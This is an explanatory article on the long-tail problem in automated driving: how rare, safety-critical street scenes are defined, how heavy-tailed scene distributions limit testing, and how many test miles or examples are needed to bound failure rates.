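# The long-tail problem in automated driving: covering rare, safety-critical street scenes in training and testing data

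## What counts as a rare, safety-critical street scene?

An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driver supervising. Most scenes it encounters are routine, such as cars keeping to their lanes, people waiting at kerbs and lights changing. The long-tail problem is the difficulty of preparing the system for the very many kinds of scene that are each rare but together make up a share of driving risk too large to ignore. Developers face this problem both when they collect examples for the system to learn from and when they test whether it has learned enough.

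A motorcyclist has come off the bike and lies in the lane, facing the approaching traffic, as a robotaxi comes round the bend. The car's perception system turns data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves) into detected objects, road layout and signals. It has to identify the rider without an upright outline or walking legs to detect. The helmet may be the largest thing in view, and the motorcycle may have slid twenty metres further on. The system might detect a person, a piece of debris, or nothing. The planning software uses that result to choose the car's path, and a path that is reasonable for a flattened cardboard box could kill the rider.

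A snapshot of this road and everyone on it is a scene, and the sequence that includes the preceding seconds, when the bike wobbles and goes down, is a scenario. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022) use the two words in the same way in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*. The fall does not take the robotaxi outside its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developers designed it for. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that nobody can specify an ODD in full detail, because the possible combinations of light, texture, colour and position are practically infinite. A fallen rider can therefore be well within the ODD even if no engineer anticipated one.

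A perception model learns from training data, and developers measure it on separate test data. Abrecht and colleagues at the supplier Bosch treat both as samples from the world in which the car will drive, and a sample can miss things. If the training data contain no rider lying on the road, the model may not recognise one, and developers will not see the failure in the test scores if the test data contain none either.

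### Rare, under-represented, difficult, dangerous

Researchers usually call such scenes corner cases or edge cases, and their definitions tend to conflate several properties. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes corner cases as data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation, and of which datasets hold few or no examples. *Detecting Corner Case in the Context of Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, 2022) defines them by how rarely they are recorded. These definitions involve at least four properties, each of which can occur without the others.

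A vintage car parked at the kerb is rare on the road but not safety-critical. A driver may go weeks without passing one, but a large recording fleet collects plenty. A detector can recognise the wheels and outline, and even if it mistakes the car for a modern hatchback, the robotaxi should pass it the same way.

If a developer records only in summer, bare trees will be under-represented in the data, although they are common on winter streets. The model will probably still detect the road and the cars beneath the branches, and mislabelling a twig does not endanger anyone.

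Semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, can make errors along the ragged edge of a distant hedge against a wall, however many hedges they have seen. This case is difficult but neither rare nor safety-critical, because hedges are common both on streets and in the datasets, and the error has no consequence.

Overtaking a cyclist in daylight is dangerous if the car misreads the situation, but it is common. Training data contains many examples, and a good detector finds the cyclist easily.

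The fallen motorcyclist plausibly has all four properties, which may be why people so readily switch between them when discussing such scenes. For safety, what matters is risk, which Abrecht and colleagues define as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity. By that definition, a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a frequent one with mild consequences. Difficulty affects how likely the misreading is, but doesn't indicate how bad it would be.

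Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, make the gap between visual error and danger measurable. The usual score for segmentation, intersection over union, divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either of them covers, so every wrong pixel costs the same. Their version multiplies the wrong pixels by a weight:

weighted score = TP / (TP + w × (FP + FN))

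TP counts the pixels that the model correctly assigned to a class, FP those it wrongly assigned and FN those it missed. The weight w increases when, for example, the object is close, a collision is imminent, or the class is a vulnerable one such as pedestrians. In a toy example, the same error, repeated nine times, scores 0.47 on the ordinary measure. Where the misread object is a person, the weighted score drops from 0.46 to 0.37 as the person gets closer. The researchers chose the weights, so the exact figures mean little, but the example shows how an ordinary perception score can hide the errors that matter most.

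The danger an object poses also depends on the situation, which a catalogue of strange objects would not capture. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExceptionDrive*, a test set for planning software, that the same vehicle may require the car to stop if it blocks the lane, to yield if it occupies an intersection, or to steer around it if the adjacent lane has room.

### The kinds of rarity

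Some objects are rare. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), the safety engineer Phil Koopman mentions a stop sign he has seen at naval air stations, where drivers yield to crossing jet fighters. More often, a common object has an unusual appearance. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently trained it on neither rain nor construction zones, so its training data included few yellow raincoats or work vests, and it misclassified yellow things as road signs.

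Layouts can be rare too. Work zones are the standard example, because cones and barriers temporarily override the painted lanes. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) collected such scenes from dashcam videos in 17 US cities in *Dash2Sim*. Some of them require the driver to cross a double yellow line, which is wrong nearly everywhere else. Behaviour can also be rare even when the objects and layout are ordinary, as when a driver ignores a stop sign, or changes lane without indicating and forces everyone behind to brake.

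Rare weather or lighting may be unlike anything in a dataset, or it may fall between the conditions the dataset covers. For a dataset of dry and rainy days, a flooded street is an example of the first kind, and a road still damp after the rain has stopped is an example of the second. Koopman warns that a model with no examples of damp roads may treat them arbitrarily as dry or as wet.

Some rare scenes are new combinations of familiar elements, and these are probably the hardest kind to list in advance. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any respectable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs.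 The two cases differ in whether the pole is attached to the ground, and each clue to that (a high-visibility vest, a visible work zone, where the pole touches the road) is unreliable. Other variations include a crossing guard who holds a stop paddle out or lets it hang at their side, a school bus with a stop sign that folds away, and a student at the corner with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

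### Sorting corner cases by level

Bolte and colleagues (2019) made the first attempt to define a corner case for automated driving. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, they wrote that one exists when there is "a non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". This definition covers the fallen rider well enough but gives no way to sort cases. In 2020, Jasmin Breitenstein and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig therefore proposed five levels for camera images, ordered by how complex detection should be in theory. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) added a long list of examples, written almost as stage directions so that others could film them.

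*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker et al., 2021) extends the scheme to lidar and radar and groups its levels into layers. The table shows both schemes, starting with the simplest level, and gives camera examples.

| Level (Breitenstein) | What departs from the normal | Example | Layer (Heidecker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor values, in one spot or across the image | Dead pixels; the setting sun blinds the camera | Sensor |
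| Domain | The overall look of the surroundings | Piles of snow line every street | Content |
| Object | One thing of an unfamiliar kind | A bear stands in a residential street | Content |
| Scene | Familiar things in an unusual place or number | A storm has felled a tree across the road; a demonstration fills the street | Content |
| Scenario | A pattern that only successive images reveal | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer | Temporal |

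Heidecker and colleagues split the sensor layer into hardware faults, such as a broken lens, and physical effects, such as dirt on an intact lens. They also added a layer for cases that arise inside the software, such as when a model misses an object in plain view. Considering several types of sensor, rather than only cameras, shows that a scene can be a corner case for one sensor and routine for another. For example, a black car can disappear from lidar data but remain obvious in the camera image.

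Breitenstein and colleagues separate familiarity from danger only at the scenario level. A risky scenario is known and could end in a collision, such as overtaking a cyclist. A novel scenario is unknown but adds no danger, such as joining a freeway when the training data contained only turns and lane changes. An anomalous scenario is both unknown and dangerous. The lower levels don't make this distinction, so the bear and a pedestrian on crutches both count as object-level cases, with no indication of how much harm a mistake could do.

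The fallen motorcyclist can fit at different levels of this scheme depending on what the model has learned, which the table leaves out. He might be an object-level case for a model trained only on images of upright people. If the model recognises people in any posture, he is a familiar object in an unusual place, which makes him a scene-level case, or a scenario-level case if the cameras recorded the fall.

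Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to the whole approach on roughly these grounds. Their best example is the rush-hour traffic jam, which Breitenstein and colleagues list as a scene-level anomaly because of the unusual number of cars. Yet jams are normal for the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive by themselves but hand control back to a human on request, because those systems operate only in traffic jams. (Schmidt works at BMW.)

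Their alternative defines corner cases relative to the training data. Let x be what the sensor records, y the correct label, and P the distribution of such pairs in the training set. A new pair is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. They distinguish two types. In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks normal, but one region contains something whose label hardly occurs in the training data, such as an airplane for a model trained on the street images of the Cityscapes dataset. In a covariate corner case, the labels are all familiar but the image as a whole looks unfamiliar, such as a foggy street for the same model. Under this definition, a corner case stops being one as soon as developers add it to the training set.

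This definition is cleaner than a list of examples, but taken literally, it gives every new photograph a probability of zero under a finite training set, since no two photographs are identical. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as similar. One option Schmidt and colleagues propose is to measure how close a new image lies to the training images in the network's internal representation, which makes the result depend partly on the network. Koopman's stop signs also don't fit neatly into either type. The worker with the pole may look much like thousands of training images, and the labels "person" and "stop sign" are ordinary; only the pairing of this image with this meaning is new. Schmidt and colleagues also exclude cases where the decisive information is missing from the image, such as when an automated car has to slow down because a child may be hidden behind a parked car.

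### Koopman's edge cases

In general engineering, an edge case is a problem at one extreme of a system's operating range, and a corner case is one where several extremes coincide. In discussions of robotaxis, "edge case" has come to mean something rare or unusual, and Koopman complains that companies use the term to dismiss embarrassing incidents. He defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent or lack, regardless of how unusual it seems.

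On this view, whether something is an edge case depends on how much of it the data contain, not on how unusual it is in the world. Rain is not unusual, but it is an edge case for a car whose developers recorded only sunny days. A work vest is also an edge case if the training routes avoided construction. Something that makes every passer-by stare is not an edge case once the data contain enough examples of it. People argue online about whether an incident was "really" rare, some saying it happens on their street every week, but on this view that doesn't determine whether it was an edge case.

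Koopman then writes that, unless the equipment was defective, a vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, because it was under-trained on something. This claim is doubtful because it is impossible to refute. A model might have seen a hundred thousand images with low sun and still miss a pedestrian because glare left almost no trace of the person in the image. Calling that pedestrian under-represented seems to add nothing. Koopman acknowledges in a footnote that some will object, and replies that the objections are about whether better training is possible. That may be so, but a developer needs to know whether the model had too little training data or the image had too little information, since more data will fix only the first problem. Without this claim, his definition is still useful, because she can compare the data with what occurs on the road before anything goes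 wrong.

### Why rarely seen need not mean hard

A well-trained perception model can usually recognise a car in a colour it was not trained on, because the car still has wheels, windows and a place on the road. More generally, Abrecht and colleagues note that a network may be right about an input unlike any in its training data, although a steady supply of such inputs makes errors more likely. Even an error may be harmless. In their example, a model mistakes a new type of sign that requires drivers to stop for another sign that requires the same, so the car still stops.

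How the model works also matters. Schmidt and colleagues note that a familiar object in an odd place acts like an unknown object if the model relies on location, but otherwise poses no special problem. A tree lying across the road could thus cause one detector to fail but not another, even if both were trained on the same images.

Detectors are also often partly right. When electric scooters appeared, many detection datasets had no category for them, and Abrecht and colleagues expect that a detector will generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The detector has then found a person, but planning software that assumes walking pace may underestimate the rider's speed. With the worker holding the stop sign, by contrast, every object in view is familiar and the detector may label all of them correctly, but the car can still drive off too early.

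## How are rare scenes distributed, and how many kinds remain unseen?

A developer can train a car on fallen riders and workers holding stop signs, but she also needs to know how much danger comes from kinds of scenes her fleet has never recorded. That depends on how quickly the probability of a scene falls from the common kinds to the rare ones.

Suppose she sorts every scene into a kind and ranks the kinds from commonest to rarest. A power law, or Zipf distribution, gives the kind at rank i the probability

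p(i) = C / i^β

The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the exponent β sets how steeply they fall. At β = 2 the tenth kind is a hundred times rarer than the first, while at β = 1.1 it is about thirteen times rarer. If β is above 1, the list of kinds can be infinite, because the probabilities still have a finite sum.

The table assumes such an endless list and gives the share of all scenes that fall outside the commonest thousand or million kinds.

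| Exponent β | Outside the 1,000 commonest kinds | Outside the 1,000,000 commonest kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |
| 1.5 | 2.4% | 0.08% |
| 1.25 | 15% | 2.8% |
| 1.1 | 47% | 24% |

At β = 1.1, if a developer prepared a car for a million kinds of scene, almost a quarter of the scenes it met would still be of other kinds. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the total probability of its rare kinds falls off slowly like this, and the smaller the exponent, the heavier the tail. To halve the uncovered share, the developer has to cover twice as many kinds at β = 2, sixteen times as many at β = 1.25, and 1,024 times as many at β = 1.1.

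These shares measure how often scenes occur, and a car will handle many unfamiliar scenes safely. To calculate safety risk, she would list only the kinds of scene that her car handles dangerously. The arithmetic is the same, but the list is much harder to write because she mostly learns what belongs on it when the car fails.

### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Koopman compared two cases of road testing in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. In each, a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average, and its developers drive a billion test miles and fix whatever goes wrong.

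In the first case there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs about once per 100 million miles. Over a billion miles, the developers encounter each kind about ten times. The chance of missing any particular kind is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, so they will almost certainly see all 100. Koopman says that, with luck, they fix them all.

In the second case, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The overall rate is still one surprise per million miles, but in a billion miles of driving the developers can expect to see any particular kind only 0.01 times. They find about 1,000 kinds, or 1% of the total. Even if every repair works, the other 99,000 kinds still produce a surprise every 1.01 million miles, so the overall rate falls by only about 1%.

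Test logs would distinguish the two vehicles, whereas measuring their failure rates before the repairs would take an enormous mileage and only show that the rates are the same. Each log contains about 1,000 surprises. In the first vehicle's log, the same hundred kinds recur. In the second's, nearly every kind occurs only once, and about five occur twice.

Koopman's cases are extremes because all the kinds of surprise within each are equally rare. Under a power law with exponent β, early repairs help a lot because they remove the most common kinds, and later ones help less and less. After n surprises, developers have seen roughly the kinds with a probability above 1/n and missed the rest. The remaining surprise rate then falls in proportion to n^−(β−1)/β, where n grows with the miles driven. Halving it takes about 4 times as much driving in total at β = 2, 32 times as much at β = 1.25, and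 over 2,000 times as much at β = 1.1.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that a simple cycle of test driving and fixing failures might never make automated vehicles acceptably safe. The vehicles would also need to recognize when they face something unexpected and cope with it.

The ceiling poses a problem for ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise without any component breaking. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers following the standard should evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and prove by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, developers may lack the resources to find enough of the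 unknown hazardous scenarios to be confident of this, even if everything they know about the vehicle suggests it is safe enough.

### What researchers have measured

Koopman titled his slide "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and he was right to include the question mark. The ceiling follows from the shape of the distribution, and there is less evidence about that shape than the popularity of the phrase "long tail" might suggest.

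Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use a count of city driving scenarios that other researchers derived from US Department of Transportation data. Of its six scenario types, one is very common and several are rare, with the rarest making up 0.19% of the total. This distribution is compatible with a long tail, but many different curves would fit six points. Those researchers also defined the types by hand before assigning the data to them, so the count could not have revealed a seventh type.

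Object counts per class in public driving datasets have the same limitation. Annotators count buses and cyclists because the labelling instructions list those classes. The totals can show that some listed classes are far rarer than others, but not how many kinds are missing from the list or how often a bus appears in a situation that would cause the car's software to make a mistake.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, have far more data, but about something else. They used recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. A neural network looked at the last 2.4 seconds of a vehicle's movement and predicted its acceleration 0.2 seconds later, as a mean and a standard deviation. They then measured how many predicted standard deviations the real acceleration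 lay from the predicted mean. Let δ be the probability that this distance is greater than σ. The formula they fitted is equivalent to

δ(σ) = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

Here a is a positive scale and k is a negative exponent. The tail gets heavier as k moves away from zero. The "shift" is the added 1, which makes δ equal 1 when σ is 0, as it must.

The shifted power law fits well, with an average R² of about 0.97, although the worst fit is 0.74. Many traffic models use a normal distribution, but accelerations more than five standard deviations from the prediction were on average about 71,000 times as frequent as they would be under that distribution. The shifted power law slightly overestimated their frequency. Chen and colleagues also put both distributions into a traffic simulator. Simulated human drivers with normally distributed deviations had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, compared with a real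 rate of about 2 per million miles. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which was not significantly different from the real rate.

Some of these tails look too heavy to come only from how people drive. For sideways acceleration at one American junction, the published fit puts about 16% of moments more than five predicted standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 4% of its probability that far out, so the network must have predicted too narrow a spread there. Part of the tail may therefore come from the network's error, though this doesn't invalidate the simulation result.

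More importantly for the long-tail problem, the study measured how sharply vehicles speed up, brake and swerve compared with the network's predictions. A car can brake unusually hard in an ordinary scene, and drivers may slow down gently for a flooded street. A power law for accelerations therefore doesn't establish that kinds of scene follow one too.

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an article from the automated-driving company Mobileye, assumes that the frequencies of different kinds of scene follow a power law. It uses an exponent of β = 1.25 as an example. With that exponent, its theory reproduces the slow rate at which large neural networks improve with more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua did not get the exponent by counting scenes, and the networks' slow improvement could have other causes.

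### Estimating the share nobody has seen

A developer doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution to estimate how much of it she has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses only the kinds that occur exactly once in her records:

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of recorded events and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If she has 10,000 events and 300 kinds that each occur once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 300 / 10,000, or 3%.

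This works because the next event on the road is in nearly the same position as an event she removes at random from the records. The removed event's kind is missing from the remaining records only if it was the sole example, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 events.

The estimate would differ sharply between Koopman's two vehicles. In the first vehicle's log, almost no kind of surprise occurs only once, so the estimated unseen share is close to zero. In the second vehicle's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 99%.

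But the 3% is a total for all the missing kinds, which could number fifty or fifty thousand, and it doesn't measure harm. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea in two ways. The first adds up the probability of all kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples, since a model may need more than one example to learn from. The second weights each kind by the consequences of an error. The weighting makes sense for kinds with few examples, but nobody knows what weight to give a kind that nobody has seen.

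Hauer and colleagues ask when a developer can stop looking for new types of scenario. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each occurs.
2. Add one hypothetical undiscovered type, with a probability p_new that the developer chooses, and scale the others down to make room.
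3. Simulate random draws many times to find the number of samples S after which a collector has seen every type with a chosen probability, such as 99%.
4. Stop collecting if the real records contain more than S samples, and otherwise keep driving.

In their main example, a developer has 50,000 highway samples of 45 types. With p_new = 0.0001, the simulation gives S = 46,561 and she can stop. If she wants to rule out types ten times rarer, S rises to 512,982 and she has to continue. These numbers hardly depend on the 45 known types, since the rarest type nearly always turns up last. When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, a one-line formula gives almost the same answer:

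S ≈ ln(1 / (1 − confidence)) / p_new

For 99% confidence and p_new = 0.0001, this comes to about 46,000.

The calculation by Hauer and colleagues shows that if there were an undiscovered type as common as 0.0001, the developer would have met it with 99% probability. They conclude that, with 99% probability, no such type exists, which is slightly too strong because that probability also depends on how plausible such a type was to begin with. The data in the example are invented, as they are for three of the four distributions in the paper, so the results illustrate the method but are little evidence about real highways.

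A heavy tail causes a worse problem because the criterion applies to each missing type separately. Suppose another thousand types each have a probability of 0.00001, so that together they make up 1% of all scenarios. After 50,000 samples, about 600 of them would still be missing, but the developer would satisfy the criterion for p_new = 0.0001 because each missing type is rarer than that. Good-Turing is the better safeguard here because it adds up the small probabilities.

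Both methods deal with missing kinds, but a developer may also have too few examples of a kind she knows about. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) compare the problem to biology. Finding all the classes of scenario is like finding all the species in a region, covering the variety within one class is like studying the individuals of a species, and covering single activities such as braking is like studying their limbs. Their paper develops a method for covering activities and leaves the other two tasks to later papers.

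Researchers analysed 60 hours of driving by 20 people, which contained about 2,800 braking manoeuvres that did not end in a full stop. They described each manoeuvre by its average deceleration, change in speed and final speed, and estimated the joint distribution of the three. They considered the data complete enough once the expected error of that estimate fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.003, about 800 manoeuvres are enough if average deceleration is independent of the other two quantities, but about 28,000 are needed if all three depend on one another.

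This one modelling choice changes the requirement thirty-fivefold, and a stricter threshold makes the difference larger. De Gelder and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.001 for analysing edge cases. If their fitted curves held at that threshold, the two requirements would be about 54,000 and 13 million manoeuvres, or roughly 1,200 and 270,000 hours of driving at the rate in their recordings. That extrapolation is doubtful because the curves were fitted to only 60 hours of data.

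### What counts as one kind

Every estimate of the unseen share depends on how the developer sorts the events into kinds. If she puts every person in the road among the 10,000 events into one kind, that kind has many examples and adds nothing to f₁. If she separates people by posture, clothing and lighting, a man in a dark coat lying down at dusk may be the only one of his kind, which would raise f₁. The same recordings would give an estimate of 100% if she treated every event as its own kind, and zero if she put them all into a single kind called "driving".

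Pal and colleagues used data from wearable motion sensors to show that sorting data more finely puts more of the probability in kinds with too few examples. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings contained 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78, and the share of probability in kinds with too few examples rose each time. They calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which give a kind with no examples a probability of zero, so the results leave out unseen kinds. The same percentages can't be assumed for driving, but the share would also rise there as scenes were described in more detail. Ten features of a street scene with five possible values each allow 9.8 million combinations.

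Most of those combinations don't matter. The developer wants to split a kind of scene only if the car behaves differently within it, and Hauer and colleagues describe the aim of sorting in similar terms. The person with a hand on a stop sign's pole should then be two kinds, one where the pole is fixed and one where it is loose. The colour of the person's shoes probably doesn't justify another split.

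This is a sensible rule, but it ties the list to one particular system. A detector that finds people by their legs requires different categories of pedestrian from one that finds them by their heads, and a software update can make a previously irrelevant distinction important. The developer also can't fully apply the rule before testing, because she doesn't yet know where the car's behaviour changes. Using a clustering algorithm to sort the scenarios doesn't solve this. Hauer and colleagues note that changing the measure of distance between scenarios can change the number of types, and that the clusters may not match any situation a person would recognise.

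Coverage scores have the same problem. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether the scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD). A developer can answer that only for the aspects she has thought to describe. Even if the scenarios cover all of those, she can't tell from the score how often the car will crash.

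### Roads that stay the same

Good-Turing estimation and the coupon collector problem both assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Driving data violate these assumptions in at least three ways.

The first problem is repetition. A car stuck behind a street demonstration for ten minutes may record dozens of scenes. If the developer counts each as a separate event, the demonstration no longer counts as something seen only once, and her estimate of the unseen share comes out too low. She should count it as one event, which means she must also decide where events begin and end.

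The scenes a fleet records also depend on where it drives. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. A developer who records only in the plains could find almost nothing new for months and wrongly conclude that her list was complete. Some kinds of scene are even more local. Koopman's examples include students who run across a busy road from their buses just before class, the chaos outside schools on the first day of term, and the "Pittsburgh Left", which a fleet recording in another city would miss however many miles it drove.

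Roads also change with time. Recordings made before electric scooters appeared contain none. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, warns that any change to the operating environment or any software update may invalidate earlier experience. The 3% in the example is therefore an estimate for the roads, seasons and definitions that produced the 10,000 events. For a new city, the developer would do better to drive there for a while, sort the new events by her old definitions, and count how many fit no existing kind.

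### Is the tail enumerable?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye accept that the tail is huge, but argue that "it is enumerable once you have the right semantic tools to point at it". Their tool, Meteor, uses a vision-language model (trained on both images and text) to describe in words what the driving software's failures have in common. Meteor then looks for more examples to check whether the failure repeats.

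Kinds of failure may be far fewer than kinds of scene, which is the best argument for their view. In one of their examples, the tool's hypothesis is that a detector recognises a person only when the head, torso and legs are visible in the usual arrangement. If that is correct, the same fault could explain why it misses someone whose feet are behind a car bonnet, someone in draped clothing and perhaps the fallen motorcyclist. Fixing it would address many rare scenes at once, including some the developer had never recorded.

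Koopman writes that there are, "for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases". They include combinations of ordinary things whose meaning depends on local customs and events. He thinks the world changes too much, and the tail may be too heavy, for developers to find enough rare events for vehicles to handle everything on their own. He also doubts that developers can always fix the problems they find, because extra training on a known problem sometimes fails.

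Part of the disagreement is about the word "enumerable." It might mean that a developer can name each kind of failure when she comes across it, which Koopman could accept, since he names plenty of edge cases himself. It might also mean that she can list every kind, or enough of them that the rest hardly matter. Only this second claim would remove the heavy-tail ceiling, and Mobileye's article does not establish it. The article gives a few named examples, such as passengers spilling out of a bus and an airplane on the road, but includes no count of how many kinds the tool has found or how quickly new ones still appear.

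Mobileye's definition also makes the claim too easy to satisfy. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the tool can name. Checking against further examples filters out names that don't correspond to a real weakness, but it doesn't detect weaknesses the tool can't name. A detector might fail repeatedly because of some combination of texture and angle that no short description captures. Under this definition, such a failure could be mistaken for a random error, and the list would look more complete than it is.

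Koopman's position also has a weakness, because we can't judge from the number of kinds of scene whether a car is safe enough. An infinite number of possible scenes can carry a very small total risk, as the β = 2 row of the table shows. He seems to agree, because he says that what matters is whether people will accept the risk from the edge cases that remain, not whether every one has been caught.

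A developer with a large fleet could test the two views against each other by plotting the number of distinct kinds of failure against the number of failures recorded. The developer would need to keep the driving software unchanged during the test and fix the rules for naming failures in advance, preferably with outside reviewers checking that the names are neither too broad nor too narrow. If the list of kinds is nearly complete, the curve should flatten and the share of failures that are the only ones of their kind should fall towards zero. Both patterns should hold when the fleet moves to a new city or drives through another winter. Under a power law with β = 1.25, ten times as many failures would reveal about six times as many kinds, and the curve would keep climbing. The developer would also have to record how serious each new kind was, because a curve that climbs only through trivial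 errors would support Mobileye's view more than Koopman's.

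## How many test miles would it take to measure failures in rare scenes?

A developer can learn what she may have missed by counting kinds of failure, but not how often her car fails. The obvious way to measure that rate is to drive the car and count the failures. If failures are rare, she may drive a very long way without seeing one, so she needs to know how much a failure-free record proves.

### The zero-failure bound

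If a car fails with probability r in each mile, independently of every other mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − r)^n. The developer wants n to be large enough that this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r. If the true rate is r or higher, she has at most a 5% chance of driving 3/r miles without a failure. Statisticians therefore say that a failure-free drive of that length shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below r. As with the stopping rule of Hauer and colleagues, the 95% is not the probability that the rate is below r.

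In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this bound to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A car as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing the test, and one ten times safer would have about a 75% chance. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

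Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than bounding it. To estimate it to within 20%, developers would have to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement, and 11 billion with an 80% chance. Detecting a 5% improvement with an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

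| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a 20% improvement, with 80% probability | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly matters for a 20% improvement, because 5 billion miles would produce about 43 deaths, but it matters for large improvements. For an 80% improvement, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles. Human drivers would have only about two deaths in that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be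 weak evidence that the car is safer than human drivers. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. Two or fewer deaths over that distance would be convincing evidence, and a car that is 80% safer would have an 87% chance of achieving this.

Others object to the fleet size that RAND assumed. On the mailing list where Koopman posted his warning about software updates, Derek Jones called RAND's estimate of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would finish in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before mass use, and 100,000 cars on public roads are already in mass use. He added that aviation regulators face the same difficulty, since they can see that most large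 airliners have been safe but have to judge whether a new type will be.

### Applying the bound to perception

The bound applies to scenes as well as miles. To show that a perception system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people lying in the road, a developer needs about 3,000 independent examples without a miss. If the test cars encounter one such person per million miles (a rate chosen only for illustration), collecting the examples would take about 3 billion miles, or 137 years of driving for RAND's fleet of a hundred cars.

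Even then, the result applies only to the mix of people in her examples. If nine out of ten were lying in daylight, she has only 300 examples at night, enough to show that the miss rate at night is below 1% but no lower.

Video seems to offer a shortcut. A camera taking ten pictures a second records fifty images of a rider in five seconds, so sixty encounters would supply 3,000 images. But the fifty images show the same person in the same jacket, posture and light, and a detector that misses the rider in one will probably miss them in the next. A standard formula approximates how much information the repetition costs:

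effective number of examples = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of images, m is the number per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.9, the 3,000 images provide about as much information as 67 independent examples. If the detector found the rider in every image, the developer could claim a miss rate below about 4.5%, a limit 45 times higher than the one she wanted to claim.

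Testers should count encounters with a fallen rider rather than frames, and record a miss if the system fails to detect the rider while the car still has room to stop. Losing the rider for a single frame may be harmless. Detecting the rider only in the last ten frames may be fatal, but a frame-based score would count those frames as correct detections. Separate encounters can also be related, for instance if two riders fall on the same icy bend in one evening.

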